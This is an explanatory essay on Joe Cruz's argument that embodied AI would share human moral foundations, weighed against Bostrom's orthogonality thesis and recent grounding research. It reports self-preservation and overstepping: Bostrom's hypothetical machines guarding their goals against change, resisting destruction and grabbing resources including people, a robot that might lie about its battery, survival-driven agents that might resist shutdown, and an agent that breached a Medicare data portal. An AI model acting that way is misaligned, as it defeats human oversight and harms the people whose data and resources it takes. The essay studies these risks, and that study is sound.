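# Joe Cruz's Argument That Embodied AI Would Share Human Moral Foundations

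## Background: the worry about machine values, and two theories about human minds

Value alignment is agreement between an artificial intelligence (AI) system's goals and human values. Some people who study AI worry that a system could plan better than any person and still pursue something that people find worthless or dreadful. Joe Cruz, a professor of philosophy at Williams College who works on the mind and cognitive science, addressed this worry in January 2019 at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Honolulu. In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Cruz (2019) argued that any machine as fully intelligent as a human being will need a body in a world it shares with others, and that living this way will give it the same moral foundations as ours.

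### Bostrom's case for worry

Cruz sets out to answer the worry as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) presents it in *The Superintelligent Will*, which warns against assuming that other minds would resemble ours. Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill seem to us like opposite extremes of humanity, but their brains are nearly the same, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An intelligent alien would be stranger, but it would have evolved, so Bostrom would not be surprised to find that it cared about food, injury and offspring, or that it resented free-riders if it came from a social species. He argues that an AI need not care about any of these things. Bostrom accepts that creatures with similar histories may end up with similar motives, but he and Cruz disagree about whether an intelligent machine could lack such motives entirely.

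Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles on a graph, where nearly every point is a possible agent. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, or bringing about as many paperclips as possible.

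One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good, and that seeing what is good would make the agent want it. David Hume held in the eighteenth century that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, the objection fails. But philosophers still argue about Hume's view, and Bostrom does not want his thesis to depend on it, so he gives three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate on their own. The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the motivating beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire, although it still pushes the world towards some outcome.

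Bostrom argues that even if objective moral facts exist, and anybody who fully understands them is moved to act on them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never minds a pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. He may be, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants, and that skill is what matters for predicting what a powerful machine would do.

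All this makes the orthogonality thesis hard to refute, but also modest. It is a claim about what is possible, and "intelligence" here means only skill at finding means to an end. It does not establish how often alien goals will appear in the machines that people actually build. For that, Bostrom needs the further claim that it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one with human-like values. In this paper he asserts that claim more than he argues for it. Cruz grants that a misaligned machine is possible but disputes how likely one is.

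Bostrom argues that even a machine whose only final goal is to calculate pi could be dangerous. His reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for nearly any end, so agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. He discusses staying in existence, protecting one's present goals from change, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. The machine calculating pi, for example, would stop producing digits if it were destroyed or if somebody changed its goals, so it has a reason to prevent both.

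The trouble starts with resources, because matter and energy are useful for almost any project, and even a machine with a limited goal may want unlimited amounts of them. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep spending resources on recounting them, since each check makes success a little more certain. It has no reason to stop unless checking means giving up something it cares about.

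A machine that wants the same means as people, even for different ends, is more likely to come into conflict with them. A paperclip maximiser would want the steel, land and electricity that people want, and none of its final goals would give it a reason to leave us a share. People might also threaten its plans, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that "they certainly constitute physical resources." He allows that such a machine might behave well while that best served its goals, but it would stop if it expected a world without people to produce more paperclips or more digits of pi.

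Bostrom's starkest picture, in which a machine expands without limit, concerns a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Among agents of similar power, he writes, strategic considerations complicate matters in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Cruz has a world of many such agents in mind, and he draws nearly the opposite lesson from its scarcity. He argues that morality begins when agents who must share finite resources have to take one another into account.

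### Embodied cognition

Cruz thinks Bostrom has left out the body, and he bases his correction on a research programme called embodied cognition. Cognitive scientists have traditionally treated the mind as something like a program that runs on the brain. On this view, the senses turn light and sound into symbols, the brain transforms the symbols according to rules, and the result is a sentence or a movement. Researchers in embodied cognition hold that one must explain thinking through the body and its surroundings as well as the brain, but they agree on little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* identifies three themes in their work. Some hold that a creature's body limits the concepts it can form. Some want to replace symbols and inner representations with other tools of explanation. And some hold that the body, perhaps together with parts of the world, is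 part of the thinking system and not just an influence on it.

One of Cruz's examples comes from *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, and concerns navigation on a US Navy ship. Close to land, the crew works out the ship's position about every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three known landmarks through an instrument that shows the compass bearing. They report the bearings to a recorder on the bridge, who logs them and repeats them aloud, and a plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship lies inside the small triangle where the lines cross.

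The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the whole task is too much for any single person, but a team of specialists can manage it. Cruz counts the instruments, the customs for passing information along and the navigator's trained habits of attention as parts of the computation. This is a good example of how much thinking depends on tools, colleagues and training, but it is less clearly an example about bodies. Hutchins also still treats thinking as computation. Penguin Random House's summary of *Cognition in the Wild* describes the navigation team as a computational system, so the computation happens across the bridge rather than inside one person's head.

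A leech swims by sending waves down its flattened body. Cruz reports that when experimenters work with a partly dissected leech, without the normal feedback from water, the nerve cells that drive swimming fire too slowly to produce useful movement. An intact leech in water does swim. He concludes that some commands from the nervous system are inert without feedback from the environment.

"Inert" is too strong, because a leech's nerve cord still produces a recognisable swimming rhythm after experimenters remove it from the body, as *Biological clockwork underlying adaptive rhythmic movements* (Iwasaki, Chen and Friesen, 2014) explains. The isolated cord is slower, taking 700 to 900 milliseconds per cycle compared with about 330 for a whole leech in water, and its activity forms roughly half as many waves from front to back. The surroundings also affect how leeches move. In a fluid 400 times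 as viscous as water, they slowed to about 500 milliseconds a cycle, bent into more waves and barely moved forward. In air, leeches without brains more or less stopped sending waves towards the tail, and the two ends of the body moved up and down together.

Iwasaki and colleagues then built a mathematical model of the animal, in which sensors in the body wall send signals about muscle tension back to the nerve cord. With that feedback, the model leech adapted its movements to water, thick fluid and air without detailed guidance from a brain. To make the model match a real leech in water, the researchers also had to increase the steady excitation that drives the cord. The nervous system generates its own rhythm, and the body and the water shape it into swimming suited to the surroundings.

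The leech and the navigators support a modest claim, that the body and its surroundings shape thought and behaviour. A strong claim is that thought, or at least real intelligence, is impossible without a body. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012) distinguish the two and regard the strong claim, "intelligence requires a body", as the trivial meaning of embodiment. They think the more important consequences concern how brain, body and environment produce behaviour together.

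The strong claim does not follow from the idea that the body is part of the thinking system. Critics reject that idea and say the body's role is merely causal. But even if the human body is part of the human mind, other minds might not need bodies, just as steamships don't need the sails that help move a sailing ship. Cruz himself reads embodied cognition largely as methodological advice to study the wider system of brain, body and world, because insights are likely to come from there. He accepts that it does not rule out, as a matter of metaphysics, a mind that treats its body and surroundings merely as data. His thesis still needs something close to the strong claim, since he holds that any genuinely intelligent AI will have to have a body, or at least perceive and think as if it had one.

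The idea that bodies limit the concepts their owners can form may even count against Cruz. If it is true, creatures with different bodies should understand the world differently. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who gave an early defence of the idea, suggested that spherical beings could not develop some human concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly calls this suggestion speculative, since no such beings exist to test. But anyone who relies on this part of embodied cognition has to ask both whether a machine has a body and how much that body resembles ours.

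### Moral foundations theory

For the moral half of his thesis, Cruz claims only an affinity with moral foundations theory, a psychological account of where moral judgements come from. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt listed six foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each is an evolved readiness to feel quick approval or disapproval at a certain kind of event, such as a child in pain, a cheat who prospers or a bully who pushes others around. Reasoning mostly comes afterwards, when people look for arguments to support what they already feel.

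The theory goes back to Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*. (Cruz's bibliography cites it as "Haidt and Craig", but the second author is Craig Joseph.) They initially proposed four foundations, concerned with suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity, and named loyalty to one's group as the best candidate for a fifth.

Haidt and Joseph trace care, for example, to the long dependence of primate infants, especially human ones, on adults. Mothers who were good at noticing a child's distress raised more surviving children, and over many generations children's signals of distress came to bring their mothers' help. The accompanying emotion is compassion, which people now also feel for other people's children, starving strangers on television and baby seals. Cultures build the virtue of kindness on it. Haidt and Joseph think people learn some moral intuitions more easily than others,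 not that babies are born with a moral code. They compare moral intuitions with fears: people have few fears at birth, but they learn to fear snakes very easily and flowers hardly at all.

Haidt and Joseph's evidence in 2004 was thin. They took five scholarly works: two on what all cultures share, two on how cultures differ, and one on the roots of morality in other primates. They listed the social situations that people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad, and counted how many of the five works mentioned each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity based on separate research, including their own.

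A count like that can show that a concern is widespread, but not why. Haidt and Joseph themselves describe the rival explanation, which is that all cultures have to divide resources, care for children and settle disputes, and have often found similar solutions. If anything, that explanation is closer to Cruz's view than the theory he cites is. Cruz's foundations of morality are conditions of life (finite resources, the need to coordinate with others, a world built of shared tools, knowledge and culture), whereas Haidt's are dispositions in the human mind.

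Later evidence has come largely from questionnaires. Researchers used the standard 30-item questionnaire in hundreds of studies. In the United States, they have repeatedly found that liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and that conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. But the answers fitted the five-foundation version of the theory poorly, and a study of a shorter form in 27 countries concluded that scores could not be meaningfully compared across countries. Critics also complained that the theory ignored people's concern for equality. Atari, Haidt and colleagues responded in 2023 with *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, which presented a new questionnaire and data from 25 populations. They split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution) and kept care, loyalty, authority and purity. These six foundations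 differ from the six in Haidt's book, which included liberty.

Whatever the right list of foundations is, the theory describes moral judgement without justifying it. Haidt and Joseph point out that people can teach racism by stirring up disgust at a group's supposed dirtiness or anger at its supposed cheating, and that Hitler did both. A machine that shared all our moral foundations could learn racism in the same way. Cruz would not be surprised, since he expects AIs to be aligned with us only in the way that humans are aligned with one another.

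## Cruz's argument, step by step

Cruz does not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Artificial intelligence in the full sense means open-ended, adaptive intelligence, of the kind that people and the cleverer animals have.
2. Anything with that kind of intelligence must have a body, or at least perceive and think as if it had one.
3. An agent with a body in our world faces finite resources, needs to coordinate with others, and lives among shared tools, knowledge and culture.
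4. Human morality arises from those conditions.

Therefore AIs will share our moral foundations, and their values will vary no more than human values do.

Cruz sets a high standard for what counts as AI. The machine must cope with real settings in real time and should have faculties including reasoning, memory, perception, creativity, forethought, abstract thought and perhaps consciousness. He excludes special-purpose devices, some of which he expects people to build for immoral ends. A drone that hunts people would therefore not disprove his thesis, which offers no reassurance about such devices.

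### Isolated cognition

Early AI researchers worked on logic, chess and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Critics soon complained that these methods might fail on messier problems, that programmers might have built in the solutions, and that separate successes could not add up to general intelligence. Cruz uses the term "isolated cognition" for intelligence exercised in such closed, idealised domains. He thinks nearly everyone now agrees that it is not enough for real AI.

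Isolation differs from what the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality, the fact that real reasoners have limited time, memory and attention. A chess program on the fastest computer in the world has few such limits, but it can still only play chess.

Cruz complains that researchers who would never mistake a chess program for a mind still picture minds without bodies. Even in films full of robots, he notes, the intelligence often treats its body as one more object to figure out. He finds the same picture in Bostrom, who describes a purely instrumental intelligence that gets none of its goals from its body or from the things and customs around it. Cruz calls this intelligence "of the most arid, ungrounded sort".

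He also guesses at why people find the worry compelling. They imagine a machine without our limits of memory and speed, then mistakenly imagine it has no limits at all. A faster thinker still has to be somewhere, use energy and deal with whoever else is there. Cruz calls such constraints "pre-rational" because they exist before any reasoning starts, and he expects them to push very different reasoners towards similar decisions.

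The charge against Bostrom is only partly fair, because his paperclip maximiser competes with people for steel and land and so does not live in a closed domain. Bostrom denies that acting in the world must give an agent any particular final goals. He could grant that a body brings new instrumental goals, such as keeping a battery charged, and still insist that the machine keeps its battery charged in order to make paperclips. So Cruz has to show that having a body in a shared world affects an agent's final goals, not just point out that Bostrom left bodies out.

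Cruz bases his claim that general intelligence needs a body on embodied cognition research, and he admits that its record is uneven. In a famous 1988 experiment, people reportedly found cartoons funnier when they held a pen in their teeth, but a large replication in 2016 failed to find the effect. Cruz thinks the research programme has better support than that. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also supports his claim, treating physical limits and the metabolic energy that thinking uses as part of what intelligence is.

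In a footnote, Cruz loosens the claim to allow for AIs and future people who might live in a virtual world without literal bodies. He treats perceiving and thinking as if embodied as equivalent, for his purposes, to having a body. This avoids an awkward dispute about metal and flesh, but it creates a problem for the next step. Whoever builds a virtual world decides what runs out in it and who else is there. A character alone in its world with endless supplies has a body in Cruz's sense but faces none of his three conditions, so the argument only works for bodies in a world like ours.

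### The three conditions

For each condition, Cruz imagines a world without it and argues that nobody there would need morality, or at least that nobody would need to agree about it. He admits that all three worlds are "impossibly abstract", so a concrete example helps. Suppose a family in an old flat buys a robot that cooks, cleans and carries things.

If resources were unlimited, almost any desire could be met, and agents would rarely have to rank one desire above another. The exceptions would be desires that conflict directly, as when two people both want to win the same game of chess. In our world, two agents often need the same thing and can't both have all they want of it. Cruz lists some possible outcomes: they fight, one deceives the other, they divide the resource, or one changes its goal. In every case, each agent has to take account of the other. He concludes that planning with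 finite resources requires an ability to reckon with other planners, and that this raises questions of reciprocity, fairness and retribution.

In the family's flat, the fuse blows if the robot charges while the oven is on. At six o'clock its battery is low and the father wants to roast a chicken. The robot could charge anyway, wait until after dinner, offer to charge for twenty minutes first, or lie about how much power it has left. To choose well, it needs some idea of what the father wants and how he will react, but it would also need this to lie well. The shortage of power forces the robot to decide how to treat the father, but doesn't determine what it will decide.

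Cruz relies more on the need to cooperate. He says that if every individual could satisfy all its desires alone, their values would not need to match. But nobody in our world can flourish fully alone, so agents have to see one another as partners and not merely as objects or obstacles. He adds that much of our thinking depends on "epistemic actions", which put information into our surroundings for later use. His main example is writing, which greatly extends what people can think and do, but only because writers and readers follow shared conventions.

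The robot and the teenage daughter carry a sofa downstairs, and each has to trust the other not to let go. Later the robot writes "milk" on the shopping list. This is useless unless somebody reads the list, and nobody will bother if the robot often writes things the family doesn't need. The robot therefore has reasons to be reliable, but they come from needing other people, and a robot strong enough to carry the sofa by itself would have one fewer. In a related point, David Hume tied justice to scarcity and to some balance of power.

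The remaining condition is that we live among shared tools, buildings, knowledge and customs, which Cruz calls scaffolding. If every individual made its own tools and had its own culture, its surroundings could express its own values and there would be no pressure to agree. In our world, an agent has to enter a culture that already exists. Being a member includes knowing how to behave, mostly in ways that nobody spells out, and we call many of those ways of behaving morality.

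So the robot learns to knock on the bathroom door, not to open parcels with the grandmother's good knife, and not to tell guests what the parents argued about. The family would soon stop using a robot that kept getting these things wrong.

The robot's body matters here. Küçükuncular (2026) points out in *Robots and AI are not one moral category* that robots can touch people, block their way and bump into them, so people may experience a robot's insistence on a norm as personal pressure, where the same norm in software would feel like bureaucracy. Küçükuncular also warns that norms are not automatically ethical and that robots which follow them can entrench bias. If a family expects the daughter to wash up while her brother watches television, a robot that is good at fitting in will give her the job too. On a larger scale, Cruz similarly fears that engineers will make AIs too much members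 of the engineers' own culture, and so repeat "a kind of colonialism".

The argument is weakest where Cruz changes what he means by a foundation. The three conditions he lists are facts about the world, such as that resources are finite, but his summary refers to "acknowledgement of shared resources". The paperclip maximiser also faces a finite supply of steel, but it doesn't acknowledge anyone else's claim to it. Regarding a resource as shared, in the sense that others have some claim to it, is already a moral attitude. If Cruz's foundations are facts, every agent in our world has them, but they may not be enough to make it moral. If they are attitudes, they would do much to make an agent moral, but Cruz then has to show that a body and a shared world produce them.

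### Dogs

Cruz uses dogs to show what he thinks the usual idea of intelligence leaves out. He ranks them second only to humans, even though bonobos, dolphins, elephants and African grey parrots have serious cognitive advantages over them and an abstract measure of intelligence would not place dogs near the top. His reason is that dogs respond to our emotions, move easily through our buildings, coordinate with us, follow our eyes and treat human beings as "principal objects in the universe". He thinks any real AI will need similar abilities, along with much more reasoning, abstraction and language. Such an AI would live in our social world, and he holds that nobody can do that without also taking part in its moral side.

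The example of dogs supports Cruz's view of what makes an intelligence companionable more than his view of where companionability comes from. Wolves have bodies much like those of dogs, compete for scarce food and hunt in coordinated packs, but few people would want to live with one. Much of the difference comes from thousands of years in which people kept and bred the animals that got on with them. Cruz grants that dogs are products of "massive artificial selective pressure", but sets the matter aside with the words "whatever the origin". The origin is the important part for value alignment. If dogs suit us because people selected them to, the makers of AI may have to select for good values as well.

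### How an AI would judge, and what it would value

The smaller of Cruz's two claims about the morality of embodied AIs is that a real AI will likely need to have bodily reactions, or simulations of them, and to use them when it makes moral judgements. He cites research by Haidt and others suggesting that bodily reactions strongly influence people's moral verdicts. Disgust, for example, may explain why people condemn a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it, and dirt or bad smells nearby may influence judgements about other matters. AIs might have nothing like disgust, and designers might prefer to keep such an influence out. Cruz replies that an AI without these reactions would seem "off" to us, and that we might not count it as fully intelligent.

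He calls this "fairly modest" and says he wants to go much further, claiming that the moral horizons of AIs will substantially match ours. Neither claim implies the other. A robot could work out, without feeling anything, that the daughter has done more than her share of the washing up, or it could feel something very like disgust at damp and nothing at cruelty.

Cruz's larger claim has an affinity with moral foundations theory, but he keeps some distance from the theory. Its account of care begins with infancy, and engineers have no need to make AIs that start out helpless or require parents. He therefore doubts that the theory's specific foundations are the ones that will keep AIs within our moral range. He even considers the possibility that AIs without our biases would come closer to ideal moral behaviour and find us badly aligned. He answers that AIs would still be subject to his own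 three conditions, which "claim to be more basic" than Haidt's foundations. These could apply even to an AI with a childhood nothing like ours, since it could still have to share a source of power.

The values that Cruz draws from scarcity are reciprocity, fairness and retribution, which make sense between parties who can help or hurt each other. This more basic account leaves out care for somebody who can offer nothing in return. Infancy is meant to explain such care, but Cruz thinks AIs may lack an infancy. Yet care is what people would most want from a machine that no longer needed them. The account is also in some tension with his smaller claim, because if an AI must have gut reactions like ours to make sense to us, it needs something rather like Haidt's foundations.

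### What Cruz does not claim, and what a designer could take from him

Cruz accepts that AIs could behave badly. People have the foundations of morality and routinely do immoral things, and an AI's processor "won't explode" when it tries to do something wrong. He expects AIs to be ready to take up whatever norms of living together they find, not to hold the morality of his own or any other particular culture. He thinks people could probably build "ultramoral" machines, but suspects that these would strike us as not quite intelligent, because they would lack our pragmatism and our sense of when a little selfishness is appropriate. He insists that he is making a prediction, and that whether we *ought* to build AIs with morals like ours is a different argument.

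A designer could still take some advice from the paper and put the machine among people early, give it things to share and jobs it can't do alone, and let it learn a culture as it learns everything else. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) similarly draw on neuroscience to suggest that embodied AI trained through continuous interaction with people might develop an understanding of the world that includes human norms. They ask whether designers can add social capacities late or must build them in from the start. They caution that nobody yet knows which features of living things are essential for this and which are accidents of evolution.

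In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make the design proposal that Cruz avoids. They want researchers to build agents that can be damaged and die, and that must therefore keep internal states such as energy within the range they need to function (homeostasis). They argue that such an agent will do better over the long run if the agents around it stay capable too, so it will have reason to look after them.

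The evidence that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite poses a difficulty for Cruz's argument. In one set of simulations, two agents both had to maintain homeostasis to survive. Agents that could only observe their partner's condition did not help. They began to help only when their own drive also included the partner's distance from a healthy state. In another simulation, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move about more, but that agent's representation of its situation also included the pet's states. These agents are far simpler than anything Cruz has in mind and have no culture, but having needs and being paired with another agent that had needs was not enough to make them help. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to survive might resist being switched off, though they think a powerful agent with no stake in the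 world could be worse.

### How strong the conclusion is

Cruz states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. Early on, he says that real AIs are "very likely" to be aligned with us and that embodiment will "tend to push" them towards our moral foundations. Elsewhere he says that the same considerations "inevitably" govern them. By the end, he claims that anyone who builds an intelligent being will automatically give it a fundamentally moral outlook, "as a kind of conceptual inevitability".

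The premises do not support the last of these. Findings about how evolved creatures think can at best make a claim about future machines likely, and even "very likely" is ambitious. Suppose Cruz is 90 per cent sure of each of four things, given the ones before: that general intelligence needs a body, that embodied AIs will face the three conditions, that morality arises from those conditions, and that agents who face them will end up with the same moral foundations. Then the argument supports its conclusion with only about 66 per cent confidence (0.9⁴), or 41 per cent if he is 80 per cent sure of each. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

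An intelligent AI would inevitably share our moral outlook if nothing counted as intelligent without it. Cruz leans toward this definition when he says that a mind too alien would not seem intelligent to us. He may well be right about how people use the word. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with nearly 4,000 participants. In one, people read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, who suddenly became much more moral. They then rated the AI or the man as more intelligent, and the effect was larger for the AI. People also expected a more intelligent machine to be more moral, an inference Myers and Everett consider risky. They say that more capable models do currently tend to be better aligned, but largely because companies have deliberately trained them to be, and that a capable model without such training does not show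 the same alignment. A machine could be very good at achieving its goals even if people would not call it intelligent.

The premises do support the weaker claim that an AI living among people and depending on them will probably have to deal with moral questions, and will do badly if it can't understand how people answer them.

### Reception

Few people seem to have engaged with Cruz's paper, and nobody appears to have published a dedicated reply. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, cites other papers from the same 2019 conference but not Cruz's. One omission is weak evidence, but it fits the direction the field has taken. At that conference, researchers from a German university presented a study that, according to TU Darmstadt's *Developing a moral compass from human texts* (2019), showed that machines can learn a moral compass from human writing.

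*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes this idea much further. It argues that language models, AI systems trained mainly to predict text, pick up human values along with human knowledge, so Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. A language model planning a paperclip factory will look for machinery and materials, but it will not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible step. The paper shares Cruz's optimism and is not a reply to him. But if it is right, machines can acquire human values from text, which makes his claim that they need a body to do so much harder to defend.

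## Do intelligence and moral judgement need a body?

If machines can pick up human values from text, Cruz needs a reason why text is not enough for intelligence. His best reason is speed. He argues that evolved creatures succeed through a fast loop of feedback and correction that includes their bodies and surroundings. A central reasoner that took in reports from the body and the world, worked out the right response and sent out commands would have much more to do, he says, because it would have to represent everything first. When the family's robot takes one end of the sofa down the stairs, it has to adjust its grip as the weight shifts, because it would drop the sofa on the daughter if it stopped to calculate the forces.

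Another reason is that people never put much of what they know into words. Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright, and Cruz thinks much of what people know about how to behave in a culture is similar. A system that learns from writing will struggle to learn what nobody writes down.

These are good reasons to give a robot quick reflexes and plenty of practice, but they don't show that a system with no physical tasks needs either. The point about unwritten knowledge does imply, however, that a system trained on text should do best with abstract matters and worst with bodily ones, which researchers can test.

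### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a being could think without ever having been able to sense anything. He imagines a "pure thinker" with no senses or mental images, who judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nothing in that description seems contradictory. Chalmers holds that if we can conceive of something, it is possible unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise, such as a discovery that all thinking depends on the senses.

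Chalmers looks for such a reason in several theories. He finds it plausible that some concepts are partly made of sensory experience, and that some thinking involves the body or the environment, but he finds the case that all thinking does much weaker. He and Andy Clark proposed one of these theories themselves, the extended mind thesis, which holds that a notebook can be part of somebody's thinking. He points out that their argument assumes some thinking happens without such aids.

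A pure thinker still could not fully grasp what red or loud means, or what it is to dance. Chalmers then lets it read and write, which brings it closer to a language model. It can now think about Barack Obama, whom most people also know only through words and pictures. But it still can't fully grasp sensory concepts, which for Chalmers include *painful*. Morally, this is a more serious gap than not fully grasping red. A machine could read everything ever written about pain, and know what causes it and how hard people try to avoid it, without fully understanding what pain is.

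Chalmers's conclusion is about what is possible, and he does not claim that language models actually think. Cruz already grants that a mind might treat its body and surroundings as mere data. So Chalmers's argument defeats Cruz only where Cruz calls a shared moral outlook conceptually inevitable. How much a system without a body can understand in practice is a question for experiments.

### What language models miss

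In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on scales that human volunteers had used. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, didn't directly concern the senses or movement. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another.

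On the scales that didn't mention the senses or movement, the models did no worse than another person in 16 of 28 comparisons. They did so in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. A defender of embodied cognition would predict this order, though Xu and colleagues suggest that people may simply write less about movement.

But all six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which had no body but had trained on images as well as text. It improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on scales connected with vision, so the images may have helped, although the two models also differed in other ways. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that images help. Models scored only 50 to 70 per cent on its task about sensory contrasts, and those with vision did no better than their text-only counterparts.

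Newer models have a less expected gap, in how often they associate words with feelings. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, as human volunteers had done earlier. They sorted the answers into the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and mere verbal association. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Overall, they mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people, though often for different words. Compared word by word, the best model's mix of answers had a correlation of about 0.37 with people's, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did not reliably do better.

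The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly how strongly they associated words with each of 14 things, including emotion and morality. The best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and on this task larger models did perform better. The models seem to contain a good deal of information about which words people connect with feelings, but they don't use it as people do unless asked.

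A model can also gain some of the missing knowledge without a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of how words are experienced through the senses and movement. The correlation between the model's pattern of word similarities and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. A model trained only on the sensory ratings also improved somewhat on the movement ratings.

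All these studies measure how much a model's answers resemble people's, not how intelligent the model is. A system could judge smells differently from people and still be an excellent engineer. Cruz needs the resemblance for his conclusion about morals, but his premise is about intelligence, and the best evidence of intelligence is what the systems can do.

### What systems without bodies can do

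In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Cruz could fairly call mathematics isolated cognition, since a proof has fixed rules and other people's needs don't interrupt the work.

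Software work is much messier than the Tower of Hanoi. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, from July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. A job like that involves working through a large system that other people built and finding out what has broken along the way. But it is still work on text, and a computer can check much of it, so it falls some way short of Cruz's standard of coping with real settings in real time.

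Cruz might reply that these systems rely on our bodies, since they learned from the writing of people who have hands and get hungry. Chalmers also says that text about the senses gives a model a kind of indirect grounding. This reply preserves part of the premise, but Cruz then loses the next step of his argument, because if other people's bodies are enough, the machine itself need not run short of anything or depend on anybody. A software agent that shares computing time and files with other agents may also face something like Cruz's three conditions without having a body.

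### Cruz's later view

Cruz has since raised these questions himself. On the traditional view, thinking is computation over inner representations. *How Does Having a Body Make a Difference?* (Cruz 2025), a handout for an October 2025 talk at the University of South Florida, sets out how a defender of that view could answer each main argument for embodied cognition.

One argument against the traditional view is that we seem to experience the world directly, without representing it first. The traditionalist can answer that experience misleads us about what goes on inside us. Another argument draws on robotics and on the fast coupling of body and world, but it may show only that earlier researchers were wrong about what a mind has to represent and how quickly it has to compute. Cases like the navigators on their ship may show that we can draw the boundary of a thinking system in different places.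 The traditionalist can reply that wherever we draw it, what matters is still the representation and computation inside.

Cruz thinks these arguments probably defeat older versions of the traditional view, in which the mind works on clearly defined symbols. He also sees a danger in the replies, because if the boundaries can go anywhere, the whole universe might count as one computation with no separate thinkers. He concludes that "bounded bodies are necessary for there to be the phenomenon of intelligence", and says he is tempted to treat bodies as local systems of low entropy, meaning pockets of order that hold together against their surroundings.

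This is a weaker claim than the one he made in 2019. A pocket of order needs energy, so it might still face finite resources, but it doesn't obviously need colleagues or a culture. A computer in a data centre might qualify as one. In his abstract for the talk, on his *Research* page, Cruz still maintains that embodiment makes "a genuine difference", though he admits that it is hard to say exactly why.

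The same page has his abstract for a 2026 talk in Glasgow on consciousness, where he argues that we think we have a special inner quality because we can't represent the finest details of our own processing. A language model with the right kind of blind spot might come to think of itself as conscious in the same way. He thinks current models are very likely not conscious but allows that they might be. This suggests that he no longer expects AI to need a robot body for every important feature of a mind, though it doesn't contradict the 2019 paper, which listed consciousness only as a possible part of full intelligence.

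### "Too far beyond the pale"

Cruz has a reply to Bostrom that doesn't depend on this evidence. He says an intelligence "too far beyond the pale" will not seem like intelligence to us. It might have the goal-directed cleverness of some animals, but not the open-ended intelligence he sees in dogs.

But cleverness can do plenty of harm. The magazine Information Age reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent shouldn't have been there, whether or not it was truly intelligent. Bostrom is worried about what AI systems have the skill to do, so his concern remains even if we don't call that skill intelligence.

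Chalmers answers a similar argument about thinking. Suppose we decide that Martians don't really think, because they lack some hidden ingredient of human thought, and say that they "schmink" instead. He replies that schminking would in many ways be equivalent to thinking. A paperclip maximiser that only schminked would still be worrying.

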